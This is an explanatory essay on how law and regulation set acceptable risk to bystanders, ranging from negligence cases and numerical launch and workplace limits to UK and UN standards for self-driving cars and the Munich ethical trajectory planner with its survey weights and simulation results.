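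In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the court approved of leaving the jury to compare Menlove's conduct with the caution of a prudent man. His lawyers had argued that he acted in good faith and to the best of his own judgement, and that the law shouldn't ask more of a man of below-average intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal objected that the defence's rule would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" (quoted by the legal research site Alexi).

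Under this approach, no one's private attitude toward risk sets the standard. Menlove could take risks with hay that threatened only his own property, but once a fire could reach Vaughan's cottages, he owed the same care as anyone else.

### The reasonable person

Lawyers call this the *reasonable-person standard*. It compares the defendant's conduct with what a person of ordinary prudence would have done in the same position, and people can be liable under it even if they were incapable of doing any better. Course notes on *Vaughan v. Menlove* from the University of Western Ontario list several reasons for using this standard. A standard based on each person's own judgement would be too vague to serve as a rule, and that judgement would be hard to prove in court. A common standard also makes other people's conduct more predictable and helps victims get compensation.

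The drivers who passed the cyclist each had a different reason, which illustrates the difficulty of proof. A court that applies the reasonable-person standard doesn't need to know their reasons. It asks whether a reasonable driver would have passed, and the answer is the same for all of them.

The standard can be harsh on people, since Menlove may have done his honest best. It is less harsh on software companies, because a company that can't build a car to the required standard can decide not to sell it. But the standard still depends on attitudes to risk, because a judge, jury or legislature has to decide how much caution "ordinary prudence" requires.

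### The Hand formula and gross disproportion

Judge Learned Hand put a version of this decision into algebra in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore, and it had sunk with its cargo. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

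B < P × L.

Suppose a precaution costs 30 and would remove a 0.2% chance of a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is 0.002 × 10,000 = 20. The precaution costs more than that, so the formula doesn't require it.

British law on safety at work can give a different answer. It requires employers to protect their workers, and members of the public whom the work endangers, so far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel, the Court of Appeal read these words as requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A cost one and a half times the expected loss is disproportionate, but probably not grossly so. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law, has no fixed ratio of cost to risk, but as a starting point it has used a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public,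 rising to about 10 for high ones.

The table shows how much each test would require an employer to spend to remove the 0.2% chance of losing 10,000. The last two rows show what people with different risk functions would be willing to spend if the loss were their own.

| Test or person | Most they would spend | Precaution costing 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | 20 | Not required |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 2 | 40 | Required |
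| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | 200 | Required |
| Cautious person, r(p) = p² | About 40 | Takes it |
| Very cautious person, r(p) = p^2.6 | About 52 | Takes it |

Hand's formula matches the choices of a risk-neutral person who counts everyone's losses equally. For a rare accident, a disproportion factor of 2 requires almost exactly as much caution as squaring one's probabilities would. A factor of 10 requires much more caution than the smooth curve that matches Buchak's suggested limit on reasonable caution.

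A disproportion factor could express caution, but it could also reflect a view that harm to another person should count for more than the cost of preventing it, or a suspicion that employers underestimate risks. A fixed factor differs from caution when harm is likely. A factor of 2 doubles the weight of every loss, whatever its probability. Someone who squares her probabilities also doubles the weight of a very rare loss, but she gives a loss with a 50% chance only one and a half times its expected value and a certain loss no extra weight.

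The choice of test can decide whether the car passes the cyclist or waits. In that invented example, waiting imposes a burden of 10 on the owner, and passing imposes an expected harm of 8 on the cyclist. The car could pass under Hand's formula but would have to wait if a factor of 2 applied. So a public standard doesn't necessarily protect bystanders better than an owner's own attitude to risk. Hand's formula will sometimes allow a driver to endanger a stranger to save time, and the stranger then has no negligence claim if they are hurt.

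Courts and legislatures can make more specific rules to avoid repeating this calculation on every road. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more room at higher speeds. A car that leaves well under a metre falls short of this guidance, however much its owner values the time saved.

### Rockets, factories and drones

Some regulators go further and set numerical limits on the risk that outsiders may face. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the August 2026 text from a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, allows a rocket launch only if it meets two limits. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury, and the total expected number of such casualties among the public may be no more than 0.0001.

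The individual limit caps each person's risk at one in a million, and the total limit caps the sum of everyone's risks at 1 in 10,000, so at most a hundred people could each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the rocket endangers a town of 10,000 people equally, each may face a risk of at most one in a hundred million. The total limit therefore deals with Dennis McKerlie's objection about spreading danger thinly. The taxi design that exposed ten million pedestrians to a one-in-a-million risk would just meet the individual limit, but its ten expected deaths would be 100,000 times the total limit.

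The launch rules are looser for "neighboring operations personnel". The Federal Register's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019) proposed this category for members of the public who are inside the launch site or an adjacent one. Each of them may face a risk of up to 1 in 100,000, ten times the ordinary individual limit, and their collective risk may be twice the ordinary collective limit. These limits don't cover paying passengers, but US law requires the operator to tell them about the dangers and get their written consent.

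HSE distinguishes workers from the public in a similar way. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, the employer has to keep reducing the risk until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove.

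JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, uses a target for drones of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. European drone rules define an "uninvolved person" as someone who isn't taking part in the flight or doesn't know its safety instructions. An operator can reduce the assessed risk by keeping such people out of the area below.

| Activity | People outside it | People closer to it | Unit |
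|---|---|---|---|
| US rocket launch, each person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 for neighbouring personnel | Casualty, per launch |
| US rocket launch, total | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 for neighbouring personnel | Expected casualties, per launch |
| Work in Britain, each person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 for workers | Death, per year |
| Drone flight, total | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not part of the target | Expected deaths, per flight hour |

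The different units make some limits look stricter than they are. If a site launched a hundred rockets a year and each exposed the same neighbour to the maximum risk, her chance of becoming a casualty would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same number HSE uses to limit the risk of death for a member of the public. The drone target limits deaths per flight hour but not total flight hours, so a fleet that flew ten million hours a year could meet it and still kill ten people a year on average.

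People usually justify the looser limits by saying that workers have agreed to the risk, are paid for it and receive training. This is persuasive for someone employed on the launch, but less so for an employee of another company next door, who may gain nothing from the launch. The looser limits let her stay at work during some launches when the operator would otherwise have to clear the area, but this may benefit the two companies more than her.

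These limits also reflect attitudes to risk. A limit on expected casualties treats a small chance of a serious accident the same as a larger chance of a minor one if the average is the same. Suppose one rocket has a 5% chance of a failure that would injure 0.001 people on average, and another has a 1-in-2-million chance of a failure that would injure 100 people. Both have 0.00005 expected casualties, half the permitted total. A further rule sets a threshold of 0.001 for the expected casualties if a foreseeable failure happens. The first rocket meets this threshold. The second doesn't, so its operator must have a way to abort the flight or show that the rocket is reliable enough. The regulator has therefore added some caution about large accidents to a limit that is otherwise risk neutral.

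The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reached these figures through a public process. After a May 2018 White House directive to simplify the rules on commercial space flight, the agency published a proposal in April 2019 and invited comments. It issued the final rule, *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements*, in 2020. HSE took comments on a published discussion document before settling its limits. JARUS also consults on its drafts, but it is a body of officials, and its figures have legal effect only where governments or regulators adopt them.

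### The careful and competent driver

Britain's standard for self-driving cars is closer to Tindal's prudent man than to the FAA's numbers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must write a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding which cars may drive themselves. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer than they would be without them. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the law already judges human drivers by whether they are careful and competent.

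In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, a self-driving car should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, and take particular care around people at greater risk in a collision, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to a ministerial letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026). As of early December 2026, the Act's two aims are law, but the principles that spell them out are still a draft.

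The draft contains no numerical target. Some people had suggested one, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance matching the safest few per cent of drivers. The department replied that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, that collision records are patchy in some regions, and that results would be available only after it had allowed the cars on the road.

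About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, roughly one for every 200 million vehicle miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate is lower. The research the department cites on the safety of Waymo's American robotaxis covers 56.7 million miles. Rocket operators don't need such a record because they calculate their risks from models of debris and failures, which they check against earlier accidents. Engineers can predict where debris will land more easily than everything a car will meet in a town.

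Instead, the department wants to test behaviour. It cites the Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. This definition would make the standard more concrete, and would require much more skill than most drivers have.

The Act's first aim reflects the individual perspective, and its second reflects the fleet perspective. The two conflict in Thoma's lane-changing case, where a careful driver might stay in her lane even though more people would die if a whole fleet did the same. The department believes that cars which each drive carefully will together make the roads safer. This is probably true, because the traffic they replace includes drunk and distracted drivers. But a fleet can be safer than that traffic and still kill more people than it would under another available policy. The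 draft does not specify which policy a manufacturer should choose when careful drivers might reasonably follow either.

### The UN regulation

New international rules use the same imaginary driver as a standard. They require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the rules on 24 June 2026.

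There are two texts because countries have joined two different treaties. Britain and the European Union will apply the one numbered 185, which was not yet in force in early December. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the older treaty six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The other text covers countries such as the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of these countries starts its own process for putting some or all of the text into national law, and that a country that decides against this must tell the forum why.

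According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests of the car than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. This lets the rules cover designs that nobody has thought of yet, but it also means the manufacturer makes the first judgement about which risks are unreasonable.

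Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, made this objection when NHTSA asked for comments. It accepts the imaginary careful driver in principle but wants objective criteria for deciding whether a car matches that driver. It also warns that unless somebody independent reviews the safety case, the decision about what is safe enough for public roads will rest "solely with the manufacturer". The developer's attitude to risk would then govern in practice, even if the stated standard were the careful driver. The danger is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards. In countries with type approval, an official body must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, which helps if that body has enough expertise to challenge the manufacturer's safety case.

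### Whether the standard is strict enough

Many people think machines should have to drive more safely than humans. In a survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, Consumer Reports found that 68% wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones. When the previous British government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of consultation respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

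One reason to require more of a machine than of a careful human driver is that the human standard may excuse harms that a machine could prevent. Suppose a child runs into an unlit road. A careful human driver can't see her in time, but a sensor costing 50 per car could, and over the life of the car it would prevent an expected loss of 200. Hand's formula requires the sensor because it costs less than the loss it would prevent, but a car without it could still do as well as a careful human driver. Negligence law may therefore require more of machines than matching that driver.

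The Department for Transport replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, and people in its six public workshops were more willing to accept the standard once they understood this. It also says that a stricter standard could delay cars that would save lives. Nobody has defined a stricter standard, and it would add to what the UN regulation requires of manufacturers.

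Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region. Self-driving cars that meet the present standard could replace those drivers today and would kill 50 a year. Cars that met a stricter standard would kill 20 a year but would arrive later. How much delay would be too much to accept for the stricter standard?

| Policy over ten years | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Present standard from the start | 500 |
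| Stricter standard, three years late | 440 |
| Stricter standard, five years late | 600 |
| Present standard for three years, then the stricter one | 290 |

Waiting is worth it if the delay is shorter than about three years and nine months. But the last policy does better than the others if companies keep improving their cars while they sell the less safe ones. The Act allows this because its standard is a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful drivers. The department's reply about delay is therefore a good reason to start with the present standard, but not to keep it.

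Another worry is that self-driving cars could count as an improvement under a standard based on total deaths even if they killed more people outside vehicles. Suppose the human drivers' 100 victims include 60 people in vehicles and 40 on foot or on bicycles, and self-driving cars would kill 20 and 50 respectively. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but deaths outside vehicles would rise by 25%.

To address this, the sixth draft principle says manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That would presumably rule out the example, although the draft doesn't define "disproportionate", and the word seems to allow some increase. The evidence so far doesn't suggest such a trade. Waymo says its cars have had 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would, and 82% fewer that injure cyclists. These figures cover one company in American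 cities, and one junction could have become more dangerous even if such crashes fell by 92% across a city. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, points out that human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions, so a car might beat the average and still do worse than a sober, experienced driver in the rain.

### Local views

A national standard gives people who live on a narrow medieval street the same protection as people who live on a wide new road, even if those on the narrow street would like more. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that the national government decides whether companies may test self-driving cars in London, and that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, has no part in that decision. The government also issues permits for driverless passenger services,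 but only with the authority's consent. The committee wants the authority to issue these permits instead. It is also not convinced that safety results from American cities will hold on London's streets.

Similar views are common in the United States. In the same 2024 survey, 52% of adults thought their local government should keep the power to decide whether and how self-driving cars may use local roads, and 21% thought it should not.

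Governments prefer uniform rules because they make cars cheaper to approve and let safer technology spread faster. There is also an ethical case for uniform rules. If each town sets its own limit, companies may take their riskiest experiments to the town with the fewest rules, as Maheshwari and Nyholm say happened in Arizona. A town's voters also don't bear all the risk they accept, because people who live elsewhere walk and cycle there too.

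These reasons support a common minimum, but they don't show that a town should never ask for more. London's power of consent is a sensible compromise, because the city can refuse a service but can't lower the national safety standard. Refusing cars safer than the city's present traffic could still lead to avoidable deaths. A town that uses such a power has the same duty as a minister to look at the evidence.

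### Why a public decision should bind people who disagree

A fleet operator may accept that the law must set some limit, but ask why this one should bind a company whose engineers sincerely think it too cautious. A cyclist who thinks it too lax could ask the same. According to the argument from democratic authority, both have a reason to obey a limit set by a democratic procedure, even if they think it is mistaken. Reasonable people disagree about how much caution to show, and they can't each have their own rule on a shared road. If the operator or the cyclist simply imposed a view, they would treat the other's judgement as counting for less. A democratic procedure avoids this by giving everybody an equal say and letting the losers argue for a change later.

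This argument also answers part of the complaint from Chandler that nobody had asked the residents. A company can't double the risk overnight if a regulator whom voters can influence can stop it. The democratic argument also relies on real people, who already have their own attitudes to risk, so it doesn't have to begin by assuming one, unlike theories based on what imaginary people would accept.

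The authority of a particular limit then depends on who set it. Members of Parliament voted for the Automated Vehicles Act, so its general aims have a strong claim to obedience. According to the Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the Act leaves the principles to the Secretary of State, who has put the draft before both Houses and asked the public for comments. Voters are further removed from the UN regulation, which government officials negotiated over several years with help from the car industry. Most of the people who will share the road with the cars have never heard of it. A minister can object to it, but few voters will ever ask one to.

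Some of the people at risk have no vote. When the court decided against Menlove, no woman could vote in Britain, and neither could most men. The law still excludes children and many foreign residents and visitors. This matters on the roads because most voters in Britain can drive and children can't. An electorate of drivers could choose a limit that suited people in cars, and children on the pavement would face the risk it allowed.

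Voting alone can't fix this, so the content of the standard has to protect people whom the procedure leaves out. The American launch limits apply to "all members of the public", whether or not they are citizens. The British draft specifically says cars should be considerate around children. A child's parents can also vote and complain on her behalf, and a court can hear her claim if a car injures her. These protections give her less control than a vote would, and a later government could weaken the British provision. But they protect her more than a rule based on the car owner's attitude to risk would.

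## Sharing risk fairly among road users

A public limit rules out the most dangerous manoeuvres, but it usually leaves a car with several others, which endanger different people. For example, moving half a metre to the left may make a cyclist safer and the car's own passengers less safe. Even if both positions are legal, somebody has to decide how the car divides the risk between them.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) describes a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving closer to the cyclist shifts risk onto her, while moving closer to the lorry shifts it onto the people in the car. Mass explains much of this, because the lighter party's speed changes more in a collision. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind while travelling 35 km/h faster than she is. If she and her bicycle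 weigh 90 kg together, her speed changes by about 33 km/h and the car's by only about 2 km/h. If the car instead hits a 15-tonne lorry from behind at the same relative speed, the car's speed changes by about 32 km/h and the lorry's by about 3 km/h.

A car's speed and following distance also affect how risk is shared among road users. A car that slows down behind a cyclist makes her safer, but an inattentive driver may hit it from behind. A car that pulls out quickly from a side road saves its passengers a wait but gives an approaching motorcyclist less time to brake. IEAI, a Munich institute for AI ethics, points out that such everyday decisions affect who faces more risk even when no accident is imminent. Carmakers have a commercial reason to favour passengers, as the 2016 surveys about sacrificing passengers suggest.

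### German and European guidance

BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains twenty rules that a fourteen-member commission wrote for Germany's transport ministry. The members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under the rule most relevant to bystanders, people who help create the risks of travel "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

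The rule against sacrificing people who aren't involved in creating traffic risks is hard to apply to some road users. A pedestrian on the pavement is clearly not involved, and a passenger who ordered the car clearly is, but a cyclist in the same lane also adds a little risk, mostly to herself. The rule also covers only unavoidable accidents, so it doesn't prohibit passing a cyclist too closely, which endangers her but doesn't sacrifice her.

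Two other rules cover ordinary driving. Under the first, regulators should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Under the second, the cars should pose as little risk as possible to *vulnerable road users*, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle around them. Taken literally, the second rule would keep all automated cars off the road, so it needs a way to weigh a cyclist's safety against other people's safety and time.

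In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) advised the European Commission that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. They also thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does when it can't avoid a crash. Its behaviour could still be ethical, without a special rule about whom to hit, if it followed from the way the car distributes risk all the time to make roads safer and kinds of road user more equal.

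Equal protection is a demanding aim. When a car and a cyclist might collide, the probability is the same for both, but the cyclist faces more risk because she would be hurt much more badly. The car can reduce this difference by making the collision less likely or slower. Otherwise, their risks become more equal only if the car's occupants take on danger from something else, such as the lorry.

Geisslinger also cites a 2022 EU regulation under which a fully automated vehicle may not prioritize protecting the people inside it over protecting those outside. This forbids protecting only the occupants but still permits many ways of sharing the risk.

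### How the Munich planner chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned ideas like these into software. Geisslinger and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Ten times a second, the planner goes through four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds or so and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user.
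2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It takes the best level that contains any paths and calculates a cost for each of them.
4. It steers the car along the path with the lowest cost until the next plan replaces it.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain the prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the chance of a serious injury in American crash records. It depends on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is enclosed in a vehicle. It does not depend on age or sex. If a path carries a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist and the harm to her would be 0.25, her risk is 0.005. If the risk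 changes along a path, the planner uses the highest value.

The maximum acceptable risk works like the acceptable-risk limits discussed earlier, except that the car may still take a path that exceeds it if every available path does. The planner then compares the paths on risk alone, ignoring comfort and speed.

Geisslinger demonstrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming lorries. Without a limit, the car began to overtake, because the planner accepted more risk the further the car fell below its target speed. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stayed behind the scooter, without needing a specific rule about scooters or passing distances. But the planner has to look far enough ahead. A version that looked one second ahead instead of two could not properly assess the danger of overtaking.

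When a valid path exists, its cost combines risk, comfort and progress. The risk part has four terms:

risk cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

| Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|
| Total risk | Adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of road users |
| Inequality | Takes the difference between each pair of risks and averages the differences |
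| Worst harm | Takes the greatest harm that any possible collision would do, however unlikely, and raises it to a power of at least 1 |
| Responsibility | Multiplies each person's risk by their share of responsibility for it, and adds up the results |

The total-risk term is risk neutral, since it multiplies harm by its probability. The worst-harm term resembles maximin, because it leaves out probability. The power in that term only shrinks the numbers so that it doesn't outweigh the other terms. Whoever chooses the weights therefore sets both the car's attitude to risk and how it distributes risk, and the owner may have no say in either.

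### Levelling down

The inequality term can have a strange effect. Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist and can choose among three paths. Total risk and inequality each have a weight of 1, and the other terms are the same for all three paths. The second path gives the cyclist no more room than the first and brings the car close to an oncoming lorry.

| Path | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Difference | Risk cost |
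|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Close to the cyclist, then close to the lorry | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Midway between them | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.0035 |

If the road is wide enough for the third path, the planner chooses it, which seems right. But if only the first two are available, it chooses the second, which makes the occupant's risk five times as high and leaves the cyclist's unchanged, so nobody gains. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is a standard objection to treating equality as good in itself.

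With two road users, the planner will level down, raising the safer person's risk without lowering the other's, whenever the weight on inequality is more than half the weight on average risk. This is because raising the lower risk by 0.001 adds 0.0005 to the average and takes 0.001 off the difference between the two risks. The threshold is the same with more road users, if the person whose risk goes up is the safest of them.

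Geisslinger accepts the objection for a planner guided by equality alone. Such a planner would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the certain harm treats both people alike. Geisslinger therefore combines equality with other principles, but this works only if equality's weight is low enough.

Another remedy is to replace the inequality term with the highest individual risk. The totals for the three paths would then be 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.008, 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.010 and 0.0025 + 0.003 = 0.0055. The planner would still choose the middle path if it could, but otherwise it would not raise the occupant's risk. This version gives priority to whoever is in most danger, and a path never scores better just because it endangers someone else as well.

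### Asking people for the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to agree on. They suggested that countries, cultures or even individuals might want to set them differently, and cited the EU expert group in support of user choice. But the group's recommendation on user choice concerns the agreements people accept when they use a car's services, and doesn't propose letting owners decide how much risk falls on cyclists.

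Geisslinger ran an online survey to find out what weights people would choose. Each of its nine questions offered two ways to distribute risk between two imaginary people. In one question, option A gave Person 1 an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left Person 2 safe. Option B gave Person 1 a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and Person 2 a 20% chance of a harm of 1. The total expected harm is 0.48 either way. Someone who cares about equality should choose B, which splits the expected harm into 0.28 and 0.20. Someone who wants to avoid the worst possible harm should choose A.

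After excluding people who clicked through too quickly, Geisslinger calculated a set of weights for each of 247 participants. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for inequality. The three principles could account for all nine answers from 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% of people answering at random.

With these weights, the planner no longer levels down. Inequality has less than half the weight of total risk, so the first path in the example scores about 0.0021 and the second about 0.0027, where lower is better. But as long as the cyclist faces the greater risk and the worst-harm term doesn't change, the planner would add up to about 2.6 units of risk to the occupant to remove one unit from her, so total risk could rise. This may be reasonable to protect someone who gains nothing from the pass, but few participants can have realised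 that their answers implied it.

The survey also provides little information about how to treat bystanders. The questions didn't specify which person was in the car, who had created the danger or who gained from the journey. Without these details, people judged as if from behind a veil of ignorance, but Hansson's method for risky decisions starts with them. Most participants were men in their twenties, and most were German. They also disagreed widely, especially about the worst harm. Geisslinger admits that an average of their answers is a compromise and not a consensus, and suggests asking people next time whether they could accept a proposed set of weights.

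### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were deliberately dangerous. They gave every principle they tested the same weight. They compared the planner with a selfish planner, which considers only the risk to the car, and a standard planner, which doesn't calculate risk. Among the hundred highest risks in each group, their planner exposed people in the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users, especially vulnerable ones, to much less.

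Geisslinger then repeated the test with the survey weights and with planners that followed a single principle. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated crashes.

| Planner | Car's occupants | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Mixed, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
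| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The mixed planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one, and only about 6% more to the car's occupants. But it caused more harm to people in other vehicles, 4.23 compared with 3.16 for the selfish planner. These figures are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

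Most of the improvement seems to come from counting everyone's risk, since the planner that minimised total risk alone did nearly as well for vulnerable road users and slightly better for everybody else. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but compared with minimising total risk, it caused 5.42 more harm to occupants and reduced the harm to everyone else by only 0.08, which looks a lot like levelling down. The worst-harm planner, meant to protect the worst off, left vulnerable road users worse off than the selfish planner did. It ignores probability, so it treats a remote collision the same as a likely one.

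Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 reduced the mixed planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter limit of one in a million, total harm was higher, at 12.73, probably because the other simulated vehicles followed fixed tracks and couldn't brake for a car that slowed down or stopped.

This is the main reason to be cautious about all these numbers. There were also few crashes, and the occupants' totals include collisions with fixed objects. The planner accounted for uncertainty only in its predictions of where others would go, and assumed that the car's sensors had located everyone correctly. The team's university said in February 2023 that road tests with a research vehicle would follow (TUM, 2023).

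The planners usually chose similar paths, so the differences between them were hard to see in any one scenario. A cyclist passed once by such a car couldn't tell whether its planner was selfish. An inspector would need records of thousands of passes, or access to the planner's weights.

### Who created the danger

Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test because cars on fixed tracks can't take responsibility for avoiding a crash. The term reflects the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's argument in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that when an accident is unavoidable, the distribution of risk should depend partly on how far each person is morally responsible for creating the dangerous situation. This would usually favour bystanders, since someone who chooses to travel by car brings more danger to a street than someone who walks along it.

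The planner follows this idea by assigning everyone in a motor vehicle a small share of responsibility that depends on the vehicle's mass. It assigns more to people who break traffic rules. It works out where each road user could legally go and assigns them responsibility for any collision that would happen outside that area. This is partly meant to deter pedestrians, who may otherwise learn to step out in front of automated cars, knowing that the cars will stop.

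The total-risk term then gives the responsible person's risk less weight. As written in the 2022 version, however, the formula can discount that risk too much. Suppose the occupant's risk is 0.001, a cyclist who has run a red light faces a risk of 0.005, and his responsibility is 0.8. Total risk minus responsibility is 0.003 − 0.004 = −0.001. If his risk doubles to 0.010, the result falls to 0.0055 − 0.008 = −0.0025. The planner prefers lower values, so on these two terms alone it would choose the path that endangers him more. This happens because total risk is an average and responsibility is a sum. Geisslinger's later version divides responsibility by the number of road users, which gives 0.001 and 0.0015, so the result now rises with the cyclist's risk.

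Even with the formula corrected, a car has too little information to assign responsibility well. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because somebody is chasing him. A cyclist may swerve to avoid a vehicle that the car's sensors can't detect. Children are a particularly hard case. The German rules forbid distinctions by age in unavoidable accidents, and the planner ignores age, so it would discount the safety of a six-year-old who ran after a ball as much as that of an adult who did the same.

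Geisslinger treats the German rule against sacrificing non-involved people as a matter of responsibility, and says the work can't settle whether or how far to apply it. There are therefore no test results for the part of the planner most relevant to bystanders.

### What critics objected to

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the published criticism as being that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly conflict in some situations.

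The worst-harm term may be an example of the first problem. The planner's designers trace it to John Rawls, who proposed maximin for choosing the basic principles of a society. A rule for that purpose won't necessarily suit a car choosing between two lane positions with usable estimates of the probabilities, and the simulation results suggest that it doesn't.

The second point is correct, but the designers expected it. They combined several principles because each one alone gives unacceptable answers in some cases, and they use the weights to settle conflicts between them. They still lack a reason why a given amount of equality should be worth a given amount of extra risk. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports similar complaints about the transparency of such planners, including about how designers select the principles, resolve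 conflicts between them and match the results to legal and social expectations.

Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on dilemmas involving self-driving cars. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they hold that the public has to decide whom such cars should save. Geisslinger and colleagues also want a social consensus on the weights, so the two sides may disagree more about whether a formula with three or four weights is a good way to frame the question than about who should decide.

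### Estimating risk from the other person's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that planners estimate risk only from the car's perspective. Suppose a car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then moves in front of it. The car's sensors track the other vehicle throughout, so the planner rates the manoeuvre as safe. But the other driver can't see the car coming and may do something that causes a crash.

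The planner estimates two risks for every pair, the collision's risk to the car and its risk to the other road user. These can differ because the collision would hurt one party more, or because one party can predict the other's movements better. A selfish version of the planner minimises only the risk to the car, an altruistic version only the risk to the other road user, and a collective version the average of the two.

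They ran these versions in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, merging points and a motorway. Compared with the selfish version, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how well others could predict the car, and increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Total risk was equal or lower with the collective version in every comparison the team reports. The altruistic version had the highest total risk because it put the car in so much danger.

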